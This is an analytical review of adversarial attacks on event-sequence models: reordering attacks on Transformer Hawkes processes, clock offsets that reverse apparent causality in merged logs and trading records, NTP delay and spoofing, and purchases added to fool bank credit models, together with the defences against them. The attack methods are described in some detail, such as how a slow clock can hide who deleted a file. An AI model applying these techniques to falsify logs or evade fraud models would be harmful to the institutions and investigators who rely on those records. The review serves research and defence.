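The recordings probably come from the *BIDMC Congestive Heart Failure Database* on PhysioNet, an online archive of physiological measurements. PhysioNet asks users of the database to cite a 1986 article on survival in severe heart failure, and Chakraborty and colleagues cite this article for Health. The database holds a recording of about 20 hours for each of 15 patients, with 250 samples per second. Each signal therefore has about 18 million samples, more than the 10 million that Gupta and colleagues mention, so the match is not certain.

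If it is right, and if every sample counts as an event, an average Health sequence covers two seconds of one patient's heartbeat. The 10,000 sequences would include several hundred from each patient, and a random split would put pieces of the same recording into both the training and the test data. The Health results may be evidence about a manipulated heart monitor, but they are very weak evidence about changed entries in a patient's file.

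The paper's event totals also don't match its other figures. It lists 60 million events for Health, but 10,000 sequences with an average of 500 events make 5 million. The other three datasets show similar gaps, perhaps because the totals describe the data before it was cut.

### Results against ordinarily trained models

The attacked model in every test was a Transformer Hawkes process, a neural point process that uses attention to weigh past events. In the black-box tests, the attacker trained a substitute model.

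| Dataset | Correct marks (%): no attack | Black-box | White-box | Time error: no attack | Black-box | White-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taobao | 43.70 | 15.97 | 9.21 | 0.973 | 1.383 | 1.350 |
| Twitter | 60.45 | 56.56 | 55.84 | 0.082 | 0.115 | 0.120 |
| Electricity | 92.95 | 91.87 | 87.96 | 0.005 | 0.053 | 0.078 |
| Health | 63.68 | 61.67 | 42.64 | 0.036 | 0.123 | 0.230 |

With access to the model, PERMTPP reduced mark accuracy on Taobao almost to the 5.9 percent expected from random guessing among 17 marks, and lowered it on Health by 21 percentage points. Without access, it caused a large drop in mark accuracy only on Taobao. On Health, mark accuracy fell by just 2 points, though the time error more than tripled.

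Chakraborty and colleagues compared PERMTPP with four attacks from other fields, which helps show how much of the damage is due to reordering. PGD and MI-FGSM, a related attack that adds momentum, come from work on images, while RTS-D and RTS-P were designed for regularly spaced time series. On Taobao, without access to the model, PGD alone reduced mark accuracy to 19.20 percent. Reordering lowered it by another 3 points, so most of the damage did not depend on reordering. Health under white-box attack is a much better case for the method, because none of the other four attacks lowered accuracy by even one point.

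The time errors are less clear. On Taobao, PGD improved the time forecasts even without access to the model, reducing the error to 0.721, much as it had with access. On Twitter, RTS-P increased the error to 0.191 without access and 0.187 with it, well above PERMTPP's 0.115 and 0.120. RTS-P also raised the error more on Electricity without access, to 0.063 against PERMTPP's 0.053. According to the text, PERMTPP did the most damage in 14 of 16 comparisons, but in the table it did so in 13. The table has no error ranges, so it is unclear which of the narrow wins would recur in a second run.

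A fair comparison also requires the attacks to make changes of the same size. Chakraborty and colleagues could not set the distance directly for the other four attacks, so they kept the distances within 10 percent of each other. But the distance depends on ρ. When ρ is low, swapping marks adds little to the distance, which favours the attack built to swap them. They would need to report results for several values of ρ to rule this out.

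Accuracy without an attack also depends heavily on how researchers prepare the data. In the group's 2022 paper on intermittent observations, the same kind of transformer, without an attack, predicted 42.5 percent of marks correctly on a version of Health with shorter sequences. A Hawkes process, an older type of model, predicted 40.5 percent, also without an attack. PERMTPP reduced the newer transformer's accuracy from 63.68 percent to almost the same level as the 2022 transformer's. The 2025 paper does not report the accuracy of always predicting the most common mark. On Electricity, where the most common mark is on average 65 times as frequent as the rarest, that baseline might come close to the transformer's accuracy, leaving little accuracy above the baseline for an attack to remove.

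### Results against adversarially trained models

For Taobao and Health, Chakraborty and colleagues also trained victim models on examples from three of the other attacks, then ran PERMTPP against these models. The figures are the percentages of marks the models predicted correctly.

| Training | Taobao: no attack | Black-box | White-box | Health: no attack | Black-box | White-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
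| Ordinary | 43.70 | 15.97 | 9.21 | 63.68 | 61.67 | 42.64 |
| With PGD | 46.31 | 41.52 | 18.56 | 64.37 | 49.83 | 40.80 |
| With MI-FGSM | 46.53 | 41.42 | 19.94 | 64.36 | 61.65 | 53.67 |
| With RTS-D | 47.09 | 41.58 | 21.12 | 64.34 | 60.29 | 49.14 |

On Taobao, the defence worked well against an attacker without access to the model. With it, accuracy fell by about 5 points instead of 28, even though the model had never trained on PERMTPP's reorderings. An attacker with access still brought accuracy down to around 20 percent, which is better than the 9 percent without the defence but too low for the forecasts to be of much use.

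Adversarial training did not always help on Health. Under black-box attack, the PGD-trained model was right 49.83 percent of the time, about 12 points less than the ordinary model's 61.67 percent. The models trained with MI-FGSM and RTS-D roughly matched the ordinary model under black-box attack and beat it by 11 and 6.5 points, respectively, under white-box attack. Chakraborty and colleagues don't explain the PGD result. It could be a chance effect of one training run, or training on PGD's examples may have made the model rely on the order of events, which PERMTPP then changed. All three defences improved the time forecasts on Health, cutting the error under white-box attack from 0.230 to between 0.041 and 0.048.

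All the hardened models did slightly better than the ordinary one on clean input, where hardening usually reduces accuracy. There were only 2,000 Taobao sequences, so the attacked copies may have acted as extra training data.

On Taobao only, the paper also trains a victim on PERMTPP's examples and attacks it with PERMTPP. This victim predicted marks better than those trained on other attacks. Its time error was about the same as with RTS-P training, and lower when the attacker had no access. A defence should do well against the attack it trained on, so it would be more useful to test the PERMTPP-trained model against an attack it had not seen.

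### Who could carry out such an attack?

The black-box attacker in these experiments knows a lot about the victim model. In most tests, the attacker's substitute model has the same design and training data as the victim and differs only in its random starting point. Someone attacking a bank would not have the bank's customer histories or know which model it uses. Even with this help, PERMTPP lowered mark accuracy by only 1 to 4 points on three of the four datasets. A less informed attacker would probably do worse, but nobody has measured by how much.

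The attacker must also have the whole sequence, because scaling the rows and columns involves every pair of events. The attack may rewrite every event in the sequence. In the example, PERMTPP could record B at 10 minutes when it actually occurred at 11. A monitor that reads events as they arrive would have to receive that entry before B happened. The method therefore suits an attacker who can edit a stored log or a batch of training data before a model processes it, but a customer who can only choose when to pay cannot use it.

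It is also hard to judge whether anyone would notice the changes. Chakraborty and colleagues want the altered sequence to be "undetectable", but they test this only through the distance, not with a detector or a statistical test. They report neither the distances they reached nor the units of their time errors, so a reader cannot tell whether a typical payment moved by a minute or by a week. The group's 2022 paper on intermittent observations normalised the times in each dataset, and if the newer paper does the same, the errors cannot be converted into seconds without the original scale.

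### Later work on timing attacks

As of October 2026, no one appears to have replicated PERMTPP independently or tested it on bank or hospital records. The closest newer work is on event cameras, whose pixels each report a change in brightness the moment it happens, and spiking neural networks, which process such signals as brief pulses called spikes.

*Time Is All It Takes* (2026) presents an attack that moves spikes in time without adding or removing any. It separately limits how far each spike may move, the total delay and the number of spikes moved. In one test on handwritten digits, with at most 200 spikes altered, the attack succeeded in 86.1 percent of cases, compared with 48.3 percent for an adapted version of an earlier method. On a harder set of images, attacks that could also add and remove spikes did clearly better under tight limits. PERMTPP also cannot add or remove events,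 so it may leave out an equally effective option.

*Stealth Is a Relation, Not a Property* (2026) measures in seconds how far attacks move events, on the grounds that a limit on how different the data look to an observer does not limit that movement. It reports the share of correctly classified recordings on which an attack succeeds while moving events by no more than a given time on average. In one run, a method called null-space retiming succeeded on 51.9 percent of recordings within 200 milliseconds. Another method, free retiming, moved events by about 2.6 seconds on average, so it succeeded on none within 200 milliseconds and on only 0.4 percent within one second. The same calculation could be done for PERMTPP from the original and altered timestamps, provided that it counts swapped marks separately.

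## A wrong clock on one source of events

An attacker can reorder events without editing them one by one. In a log merged from several sources, such as a company's servers or a market's brokers, setting one source's clock wrong can move its events before or after those from the other sources.

Suppose events of type A occur at 0, 10 and 20 minutes, and each one sets off an event of type B on another machine 2 minutes later. The clock on B's machine is 3 minutes slow.

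| Clock on B's machine | Recorded times of A | Recorded times of B | From A to the next B | From B to the next A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0, 10, 20 | 2, 12, 22 | 2 minutes | 8 minutes |
| 3 minutes slow | 0, 10, 20 | −1, 9, 19 | 9 minutes | 1 minute |

In the merged log, B now comes 1 minute before A every time, so an analyst would probably conclude that B causes A. A Hawkes process leads to the same conclusion. If an event's influence shrinks to 37 percent of its size every minute, then with the correct clock, A still has 14 percent of its initial influence when the next B occurs, while B has only 0.03 percent when the next A occurs. With the slow clock, the figures are 0.01 percent for A and 37 percent for B.

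If A is a login on one server and B is the deletion of a file on another, the person who logged in would seem, from the log, not to have deleted the file. A detector that checks each source separately would find nothing unusual, because the time gaps between events from B's source are unchanged.

### One unknown shift per source

Trouleau, Etesami and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Hawkes Processes Under Synchronization Noise*, studied this problem for a Hawkes process with several sources. Source i has the intensity

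λᵢ(t) = μᵢ + Σⱼ Σ αᵢⱼ · exp(−β(t − τ))

where the inner sum covers every event τ from source j before time t. The base rate is μᵢ, and αᵢⱼ is the amount by which an event from source j raises the intensity of source i. If αᵢⱼ is zero, source j has no direct influence on source i. The non-zero values therefore form a map of arrows between the sources, which Trouleau and colleagues call the causal structure. "Causal" needs some care here, because a hidden third source that triggers both A and B can also produce an arrow between them.

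The model then adds an unknown shift zᵢ to every timestamp from source i. In the example, the shift is 0 for A and −3 minutes for B. Trouleau and colleagues have in mind sensors with separate clocks, or diseases that doctors notice only when symptoms appear. They treat the shifts as random errors and don't consider an attacker.

An analyst who trusts the timestamps estimates μ and α by maximum likelihood. Trouleau and colleagues first tried this with two sources, where A influences B but B does not influence A. When B's clock was ahead of A's, the estimate showed the correct direction of influence. When B's clock fell behind, the estimate showed influence in both directions, and both values shrank towards zero as the difference grew.

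The reversal in the example is clean because B always follows A by exactly 2 minutes. In a Hawkes process the delay varies, with an average of 1/β, so the result is messier. If B's clock is behind by this average, 63 percent of the triggered events appear before their causes and 37 percent after them, so the data support influence in both directions. If it is behind by three times the average, 95 percent appear before their causes, but most of them so long before that the fitted model shows little connection.

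### Estimating the shifts and the influences together

The remedy is to treat the shifts as additional parameters and maximise the log-likelihood over z, μ and α together. Finding the shifts is the hard part, because for any given shifts the program can subtract them from the timestamps and fit an ordinary Hawkes process.

As the program tries shifts that move a B event closer to an earlier A event, the influence of A at the time of B rises until the two coincide. Once B passes A, that influence drops to zero, because later events cannot influence earlier ones. With many events, the log-likelihood has a sawtooth shape, rising between these crossings and dropping at each one. Its slope contains no information about the next drop. Chakraborty and colleagues avoided this difficulty by choosing the order of events first.

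Trouleau and colleagues smooth out the jumps instead. When they estimate the shifts, they replace the influence α · exp(−βt) with

α · [ σ(γt) · exp(−βt) + (1 − σ(γt)) · exp(β′t) ]

Here t is the time since the influencing event, and σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. When t is well above zero, the formula gives almost the original influence. When t is below zero, it gives an event a brief influence on events just before it. This is impossible in reality, but it lets the program keep following the slope when two events swap order. In the simulations β was 1, β′ was 50 and γ was 500, so the artificial influence faded fifty times as fast as the real one. A smaller β′ would make the curve smoother but the estimates less accurate.

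The program starts from random values and picks one of several recordings at random for each step. It updates the shifts using the smoothed log-likelihood, and μ and α using the exact one. The jumps are in different places in each recording, so switching between recordings helps the program escape local peaks.

Even a perfect search can find only the differences between clocks, because adding the same amount to every shift changes none of the gaps. The method could show that two clocks disagree by 3 minutes, but an administrator would need a trusted clock to tell which one is wrong.

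### Accuracy at different noise levels

Trouleau and colleagues simulated 10 random networks of 10 sources each, in which about two sources influenced each source. For each network, they generated five recordings of 50,000 events, with an average delay of one unit of time between cause and effect. They then shifted each source's timestamps by a random amount and counted how many of the 100 possible arrows each method classified correctly.

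| Variance of the shifts | Ordinary maximum likelihood | With estimated shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Well below 1 | Accurate | Accurate |
| 1 | Wrong on more than 25 percent of arrows | Close to 100 percent correct |
| Between 1 and about 10 | Clearly worse than with estimated shifts | Less accurate, as the search more often stops at a local peak |
| Far above 10 | Fails | Fails |

The accuracy figures overstate performance because only about 20 of the 100 possible arrows exist. A program that reported no arrows would be about 80 percent accurate, and the ordinary method did worse than that at a variance of 1. According to the supplement to *Learning Hawkes Processes Under Synchronization Noise*, false arrows become more common first as the shifts grow, followed by missing arrows. In an investigation, moderate clock errors would mainly produce false leads, and large ones would hide real connections.

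At a variance of 1, the new method needed three recordings of 50,000 events to come close to full accuracy, far more than many login or payment records contain. The number of sources, which ranged from about 6 to 16, made little difference. The simulation also suited the method because its influences had the same exponential shape that the method assumes.

The gain was much smaller on real data, a one-hour recording from a macaque's motor cortex. Trouleau and colleagues used the 10 most active neurons, which produced 354,285 signals. Estimating the shifts raised the test log-likelihood from 0.4282 to 0.4311, and the two maps agreed on 91 percent of arrows. The estimated shifts averaged 12.5 milliseconds. Nobody knows the true clock errors in this recording, and a real transmission delay between neurons could produce the same estimated shift as a clock error.

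### An attacker who chooses the offset

Random shifts are often harmless. For example, if the reacting source's clock is ahead, causes still appear before their effects. An attacker, however, can choose the direction and size of the shift. If B reacts after one minute on average, setting its clock back by one minute puts most reactions before their causes, while setting it back by an hour makes the connection almost disappear. Average accuracy over random shifts is therefore a poor measure of a method's accuracy under attack.

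The search for the shifts stops at local peaks more often when the shifts are longer than the usual delay, and the attacker can also exploit this. The defender could repeat the search from many starting points, but this would take more computing time.

The method has more trouble when reactions always follow after the same delay. It can infer the direction of influence because delays in a Hawkes process are lopsided, with many short ones and a few long ones. In the example with A and B, every delay is 2 minutes, so the program could shift B to just before or just after A and the model would fit about equally well. Automated systems often react after a fixed delay, so this case may be common in server logs.

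A constant offset is the easiest for the defender to handle, because the model has one constant shift per source. An attacker who sets the clock back only during a break-in, or lets it drift slowly, violates that assumption. The defender could analyse shorter periods separately, but each period would need enough events.

Later methods allow other kinds of error. *ABC Learning of Hawkes Processes with Missing or Noisy Event Times* (2020) describes missing and inaccurate events with distortion functions, because the usual likelihood is too hard to compute for such data. *Spectral analysis for the inference of noisy Hawkes processes* (2024) handles a Hawkes process mixed with unrelated events without deciding which events belong to which process. Both methods rely on a statistical description of the error, but the errors an attacker introduces don't have to fit that description.

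### How a delayed message produces a false time

Many computers set their clocks by exchanging messages with a server through the Network Time Protocol, or NTP. Mills, Martin and colleagues (2010), in *Network Time Protocol Version 4*, specify the current version. Each exchange produces four timestamps:

- T1 is the client's time when its request leaves.
- T2 is the server's time when the request arrives.
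- T3 is the server's time when the reply leaves.
- T4 is the client's time when the reply arrives.

The client estimates how far the server's clock is ahead of its own, and how long the messages spent on the network:

offset = ½ · [(T2 − T1) + (T3 − T4)]

round trip = (T4 − T1) − (T3 − T2)

If the request takes d₁ and the reply takes d₂, then T2 − T1 is the true offset plus d₁, and T3 − T4 is the true offset minus d₂. The formula therefore gives the true offset plus an error of (d₁ − d₂)/2, which is zero only when the delays are equal. The RFC Editor's *RFC Errata*, a list of proposed corrections to internet standards, includes a proposal to replace T3 − T4 in the formula with T4 − T3. A reviewer objected that, for two correct clocks and a delay of 50 milliseconds each way, the change would give an offset of 50 milliseconds instead of zero.

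In the following invented exchanges, the client's clock is correct and all times are in milliseconds.

| Situation | T1 | T2 | T3 | T4 | Offset | Round trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0 | 50 | 51 | 101 | 0 | 100 |
| Attacker delays the reply by 100 ms | 0 | 50 | 51 | 201 | −50 | 200 |
| Server's clock is 3 minutes slow | 0 | −179,950 | −179,949 | 101 | −180,000 | 100 |

In the second exchange, the client would set its correct clock back by 50 milliseconds. The error from a delay cannot exceed half the round trip, so a client can limit the damage by rejecting slow replies. To make B's clock 3 minutes slow with a delay, an attacker would have to hold back a reply for 6 minutes. The error from false server timestamps has no such limit, and the round trip looks normal.

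The IETF, which publishes NTP and other internet standards, has a threat list that includes delayed packets, a machine that poses as the time source, and false GPS signals. The list does not show how often these attacks occur.

### Authenticated time, several servers and satellites

*Network Time Security for the Network Time Protocol*, by Franke, Sibold and colleagues, describes a way to authenticate NTP messages, called NTS. The client first contacts the server through TLS, the protocol that secures websites, to check the server's identity and agree on secret keys. The two then use these keys to protect the NTP packets, so the client can detect a forged or altered timestamp.

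NTS cannot stop an attacker from delaying a genuine packet, and Franke and colleagues list delay attacks among the standard's security considerations. NTS also gives no protection if the server has the wrong time, or if someone who controls the client sets its clock by hand.

Querying several time servers helps protect a client from a false one. Rozen-Schiff (2024), in *NTP Extention with Khronos*, notes that attackers can shift a client's clock by interfering with its messages or by compromising its servers. Khronos, which grew out of a research design called Chronos, runs alongside NTP as a check. It queries a random sample from a large pool of servers, discards the lowest and highest thirds of the offsets, and averages the rest. If the attacker controls no more than a third of the sample, every remaining offset lies within the range of offsets from the honest servers.

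Random sampling makes it hard for an attacker to control more than a third of the servers a client samples. If an attacker controls 10 percent of a large pool and the client samples 15 servers, the attacker needs at least 6 of them, which happens in about 0.2 percent of samples. A client that relied on one randomly chosen server would pick one of the attacker's servers 10 percent of the time. This assumes that the attacker cannot influence which servers enter the pool and is not on the client's own network connection, where it could delay every reply.

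A false or jammed satellite signal could also affect several servers at once, since many of them take their time from satellites. Sherman, Arissian and colleagues wrote in a NIST report that many critical timing systems in the United States depend heavily on GPS and need other sources of comparable accuracy. NTS does not protect against false satellite time, because a server would send it in correctly authenticated messages.

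Jamming forces a clock to run without correction, but jamming alone does not set it to a chosen time. A clock that gains one microsecond per second would be off by 100 microseconds after 100 seconds, and by 50 milliseconds after about 14 hours.

### Clock rules for trading venues

These amounts matter in finance, where regulators merge records from many firms to find out who reacted to whom. In the European Union, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1155* (2025) replaced the clock rules of the older standard, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/574* (2017), known as RTS 25, on 2 March 2026. The new limits depend on the speed of the system and the type of trading.

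In the United States, firms report orders and trades to a database called the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT). FINRA, which supervises US brokers, sets limits on their clock error in its rule *6820. Clock Synchronization*. The CAT NMS Plan's *CAT Alert 2020 02* (2025) gives a tighter limit for the exchanges.

| Who or what | Largest permitted clock error | Precision of timestamps |
|---|---|---|
| EU venues that process an order within 1 millisecond | 100 microseconds | 0.1 microseconds |
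| Slower EU venues | 1 millisecond | 1 millisecond |
| High-frequency traders on EU venues | 100 microseconds | 0.1 microseconds |
| EU trading by voice or individual negotiation | 1 second | 1 second |
| US exchanges, automated orders | 100 microseconds | – |
| US brokers, automated orders | 50 milliseconds | – |
| US brokers, manual orders | 1 second | – |

On 20 November 2026, the US securities regulator, the SEC (2026), proposed to take direct control of the CAT. According to the National Law Review's *Letting the CAT in*, the proposal would keep the existing clock requirements and extend some of them to the exchanges and FINRA for the first time. The current reporting rules remain in force in the meantime.

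An attacker can make an effect appear to come before its cause without breaking these rules. Suppose one broker's program reacts to another broker's order within 2 milliseconds, but its clock is 3 milliseconds slow. The reaction then appears to come at least 1 millisecond before the order, as in the example with A and B. The error is far below the limit of 50 milliseconds, and the clocks of two brokers who both comply can differ by as much as 100 milliseconds.

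FINRA chose the 50-millisecond limit as a compromise. In *Regulatory Notice 14-47*, it called 50 milliseconds the best option for monitoring high-frequency trading but acknowledged that firms might find it more burdensome than 100 or 200 milliseconds. Yet FINRA (2016) noted that automated systems already made trading decisions in milliseconds or less.

The European limit for fast traders is 500 times tighter, but it still allows reversals. The clocks of two such traders can differ by up to 200 microseconds, although they must record time in steps of 0.1 microseconds. The extra digits cannot settle the order of events from different clocks, though they help when the events come from the same clock. ESMA (2026), the EU's markets authority, confirmed that venues may send timestamps with microsecond precision to the consolidated tape, the combined public feed of market data.

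Enforcement also leaves gaps. FINRA's *6865. Time Stamp and Clock Synchronization Rule Violations* (2017) covers firms with a "pattern or practice" of reporting times from unsynchronised clocks without good reason, so a false offset during a single trade may not count as a violation. EU venues and their members must document how their clocks follow Coordinated Universal Time, identify the exact point at which a system applies a timestamp, and review the arrangement at least once a year. An attacker who shifts a clock for an hour could easily correct it before the next review.

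The clock rules do not apply to blockchain miners, who write the timestamps of their own blocks, and a correct clock does not stop someone from altering the log entry afterwards. The European Commission also lets firms set their clocks by satellite, provided they correct for any known offset. A firm that relies on a single satellite receiver could follow a false signal without knowing about the offset, and still believe that it complies.

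## Added purchases in bank transaction histories

A bank customer usually can't change the bank's clock or edit its records, but anyone with a card can add entries by buying things. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Models for Financial Transaction Records* (Fursov, Morozov and colleagues, 2021) tests whether a few added purchases can change what a model predicts about the customer. *Designing an attack-defense game* (Zaytsev, Kovaleva and colleagues, 2023) reports on a competition between attackers and defenders of such models. Both studies concern evasion rather than hidden triggers planted in training data.

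### Four prediction tasks

Each transaction in the 2021 study has a merchant category code, an amount and a time. The code is the mark, which distinguishes a drug store from a bookshop or a cash machine. Fursov and colleagues used data from three financial institutions to train neural networks on four tasks. The table gives the accuracy of a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a common type of recurrent network.

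| Dataset | What the model predicts | Clients | Mean length of a history | Merchant codes | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age 1 | Age group, out of four | 29,973 | 86 | 187 | 56 |
| Age 2 | Age group, out of four | 6,886 | 42.5 | 409 | 66 |
| Client leaving | Whether the client will leave the bank | 5,000 | 48.4 | 344 | 67 |
| Scoring | Whether the client will default on a loan | 332,216 | 268 | 400 | 86 |

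The figures for the Scoring dataset can't all be right. The paper lists 3.1 million transactions, which is about 9 per client, not 268. If the 3.1 million total and the 268 per client are correct, there were only about 11,600 clients.

Loan applicants have an obvious reason to manipulate a default prediction. A customer might also want to look ready to leave, in the hope of a better offer, but appearing to be in a different age group has no clear benefit. The study counts every changed prediction as a success for the attacker, although a loan applicant gains only when "will default" changes to "will repay". If most clients in the Scoring data repaid their loans, many of the changes probably went the other way.

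### Choosing which purchases to add

The fast gradient sign method can make small changes to an amount or a timestamp, but not to a merchant's category code, because there are no values between "drug store" and "bookshop". Neural networks represent each code as an embedding, a list of numbers learned in training, which the method can change. The gradient attack adds a random purchase to the end of the history, moves its embedding by the fast gradient sign method, and then picks the code whose embedding is closest to the new point.

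Suppose each embedding has only two numbers, and the random purchase is from a bakery, whose embedding is (0, 0). The loss grows as the first number rises and the second falls, so a step of size 1 in each number leads to (1, −1). If the nearest code is "fuel station" at (0.8, −0.9), the attacker buys fuel. The actual attack took up to 30 such steps and usually added four purchases, either one after another or all together.

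The second attack, Sampling Fool, generates plausible purchases with a masked language model, which is trained to fill in hidden transactions in a history, much as similar models fill in missing words. The attacker adds two blanks to the end of the history and has the model fill them at random, using the probabilities it has learned. The attacker repeats this a hundred times or more and keeps the version that does most to make the prediction wrong. In a sequential variant, the attacker chooses the first purchase before generating candidates for the second.

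Fursov and colleagues also tested versions of both attacks that replace transactions anywhere in the history. These versions require altering existing records, which a customer with only a card can't do.

All the attacks need a model to estimate how much damage an added purchase would do. The black-box tests used a substitute model trained on 35 percent of the data, while the attacked model was trained on the other 65 percent. This gives the attacker thousands of labelled histories from the same source, which a fraudster would need to steal or replace with something similar.

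### How often two purchases were enough

The table gives the percentage of predictions that stayed the same after a black-box attack, when both the attacked model and the substitute were GRUs. The number of added purchases is in brackets.

| Dataset | Language model, together | Language model, one at a time | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age 1 | 49 (2) | 45 (2) | 47 (4) |
| Age 2 | 25 (2) | 12 (2) | 19 (4) |
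| Client leaving | 62 (2) | 55 (2) | 46 (4) |
| Scoring | 73 (6) | – | 44 (6) |

On Age 2, adding two purchases changed nearly nine out of ten predictions, but on Client leaving, more than half of the predictions stayed the same. Even with six added purchases, the language-model attack changed only 27 percent of predictions on Scoring, where the customer has the clearest motive to change the result.

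The 12 percent figure is doubtful. For every attack, the paper also gives the share of changed predictions divided by the number of changes to the history. This value is 0.39 for the sequential attack on Age 2. The attack always adds two purchases, so it must have changed 78 percent of the predictions and left 22 percent unchanged. The two measures agree, apart from rounding, for all other results in the table above, so 12 may be a misprint for 22.

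Fursov and colleagues write that changing no more than two transactions on average is enough to fool a model with a probability of at least 0.8. In their main table of black-box results, only the sequential attack on Age 2 achieves this, and only if the 12 percent is correct. Among attacks that made two changes or fewer, the best changed 55 percent of predictions on Age 1 and 45 percent on Client leaving, while every attack on Scoring made more than two changes. *When AI Meets Wall Street* (2026), a survey of AI in finance, still presents the claim as a general result.

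The GRU misclassified about 44 percent of the clients in Age 1 before any attack, so some of the changed predictions may be corrections rather than new errors.

An attacker who guesses the wrong type of network may do much worse or much better than the main table suggests. Fursov and colleagues tried a convolutional network, which looks for short patterns anywhere in a history, as the substitute for an LSTM, another recurrent network. On Age 2, adding two purchases from the language model then changed only 18 percent of predictions, compared with 75 percent when both models were GRUs. But when a GRU was the substitute for a convolutional network, the same attack changed 91 percent of predictions on Age 1, compared with 51 percent when both models were GRUs.

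An attacker with access to the model could change every prediction on Age 1 and 65 percent of those on Client leaving by adding four purchases chosen using the model's gradients. Longer histories were harder to attack in the one dataset where the researchers checked this, probably because each added purchase is a smaller part of the history.

### Does the attacker have to spend much?

To test whether the amount matters, Fursov and colleagues added a single purchase to each history in Age 1 and capped its amount at values from 300 to 100,000, in a currency they don't name. They conclude that the amount makes no difference because the model relies mostly on the merchant code. In their table, though, the attack changed 80 to 91 percent of predictions with caps of up to 1,000, and 95 to 99 percent with higher caps.

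This test is hard to reconcile with the main results, where four purchases changed only 53 percent of predictions on the same dataset. Access to the attacked model may explain the difference, though the paper doesn't specify whether the attack had it this time. If so, the finding that small sums are enough would hold only for an attacker who already has the bank's model.

### Detecting the added purchases

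As a defence, Fursov and colleagues trained a separate GRU to tell attacked histories from real ones. Half of the test histories were attacked, so guessing would give 50 percent accuracy.

| Attack | Lowest accuracy of the detector (%) | Highest accuracy of the detector (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Purchases added by language model | 97 | 100 |
| Purchases added by gradient | 99 | 100 |
| Transactions replaced by language model | 42 | 66 |
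| Transactions replaced by gradient | 49 | 95 |

The added purchases were easy to detect. The gradient attack kept choosing the same few codes. On Age 1, it used only 8 percent of the available codes, and only 11 percent of its purchases had a code already in the client's history. The language model's choices were much more varied, so the detector must have found something else. It may have picked up the effect of a setting the researchers used to make the model's choices more diverse. If one code was 100 times as likely as another, this setting made it only 10 times as likely, so unusual purchases came up too often.

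The detector missed the language model's replacements most often. The model changed between 5 and 15 transactions per history on average, and an attacker would have to edit the bank's records to make these changes. A customer who can only buy things is limited to adding transactions, and the detector caught those attacks almost every time.

A bank may not be able to rely on such a detector, because it had trained on examples of the same attack and a customer may choose purchases differently. False alarms are also a bigger problem when attacks are rare. The detector's overall accuracy was 98.6 percent for the language model's added purchases on Age 2. If it were that accurate for both honest and dishonest customers, and 10 out of 100,000 customers manipulated their histories, it would catch nearly all 10 but also flag about 1,400 honest customers.

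Adversarial training also worked against most of the attacks. On Age 2, about 15,000 attacked histories were enough to make the model largely resistant to each attack it had trained on, although the language model's replacements remained partly effective.

### A competition between attackers and defenders

For the 2023 competition, Zaytsev and colleagues released a new dataset of bank transactions in which about 4 percent of the customers had defaulted on a loan. The model under attack was a GRU trained on 50,000 customers, with 300 transactions for each. It used each transaction's merchant code and amount, as well as its hour, day, weekday and month. Its ROC AUC was about 0.7, which the organisers describe as typical for predicting defaults.

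Participants could change up to ten transactions per customer, about 3 percent of the history, and each new amount had to be within the usual range for its merchant code. They could replace old transactions as well as recent ones, which the customer in the added-purchase attack cannot do.

In the first phase, the 58 attackers had full access to the model. They submitted 649 solutions, the best of which lowered the model's ROC AUC from 0.69 to about 0.25. Zaytsev and colleagues estimate from the progress of the scores that someone who obtains a bank's model might need only two weeks to break it completely.

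A ROC AUC of 0.25 is worse than guessing, and reversing the model's ranking would have given 0.75, better than before the attack. To get the value that low, the participants had to alter many customers' histories, raising some scores and lowering others. One dishonest borrower who lowered their own score would barely affect the ROC AUC but could still get the loan. The competition therefore measured how much an attacker could damage the whole system, and its results are of little use for estimating an individual applicant's chances.

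The winning attack was a variation of Sampling Fool. At each of ten steps, it generated 10,000 possible changes, ranked them by their effect on a model, and kept the best 100 as starting points for the next step. To avoid depending on one model, it chose at random between the given GRU and a set of 100 gradient boosting models. Gradient boosting builds many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. The gradient boosting models used totals and other summaries of the transactions, not the sequence itself.

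The defence track had 42 participants. In the final phase, the top ten participants from each track submitted two solutions each, and the organisers ran the attacks against models the attackers had never seen. The attacks lowered the ROC AUC by only about 0.05 on average, and some had almost no effect.

### Filtering out suspicious transactions

After the competition, Zaytsev and colleagues tested the best defences more systematically. Their own attack tried 1,000 possible changes at each of the ten steps and kept the most harmful, judged by a chosen model's scores. The table shows the ROC AUC of six models before and after such attacks. They tried seven attacks in total, including gradient attacks and attacks guided by several models, and the last column gives each model's lowest ROC AUC under any of them.

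| Model | No attack | Attack guided by the GRU | Attack guided by the single boosting model | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | 0.704 | 0.396 | 0.692 | 0.334 |
| GRU, averaged over nine random samples of the history | 0.713 | 0.705 | 0.711 | 0.698 |
| Single boosting model | 0.742 | 0.719 | 0.378 | 0.378 |
| Two boosting models | 0.743 | 0.741 | 0.425 | 0.425 |
| Five boosting models | 0.752 | 0.747 | 0.535 | 0.535 |
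| Boosting models with a filter | 0.753 | 0.756 | 0.716 | 0.715 |

The last two rows come from the team that won the defence track. Three of its five boosting models ignored every feature that an attacker could change, and these had twice the weight of the other two. The team then added a filter, a further boosting model that looks at one transaction at a time and estimates whether an attacker has altered it. The system throws out the suspicious transactions and uses only the rest. (The paper's appendix describes the best defence differently, as averaging predictions over several shuffled copies of the history, and does not mention a filter.)

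The filter can't restore a transaction that the attacker has overwritten, but losing a few out of 300 transactions matters little. Ten random changes lowered the GRU's ROC AUC by only 0.003. The harm comes from the few transactions the attacker chose, so removing them is enough. In a real bank, however, a purchase that a customer made to influence the model would still be a genuine purchase, and the filter would also discard similar purchases by honest customers.

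On the part of the data that the organisers had kept hidden, the filtered system scored 0.720 and the single boosting model scored 0.728, so the protection slightly reduced accuracy. A simpler model that used only the features attackers can't change scored just 0.631.

The filter also worked on a second dataset, where the task was to predict which clients would leave. Three changes reduced the single boosting model's performance from 0.823 to 0.388 when the attack used that model's own scores. Under the same attack, the filtered system's performance fell from 0.799 to 0.798 with three changes and to 0.776 with five.

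### Is it enough to keep the model secret?

Zaytsev and colleagues conclude that the most effective defence is to conceal the model. The first row of the table supports this conclusion. The GRU fell to 0.396 when the attack used the GRU's own scores, but kept 0.692 when it used a boosting model's.

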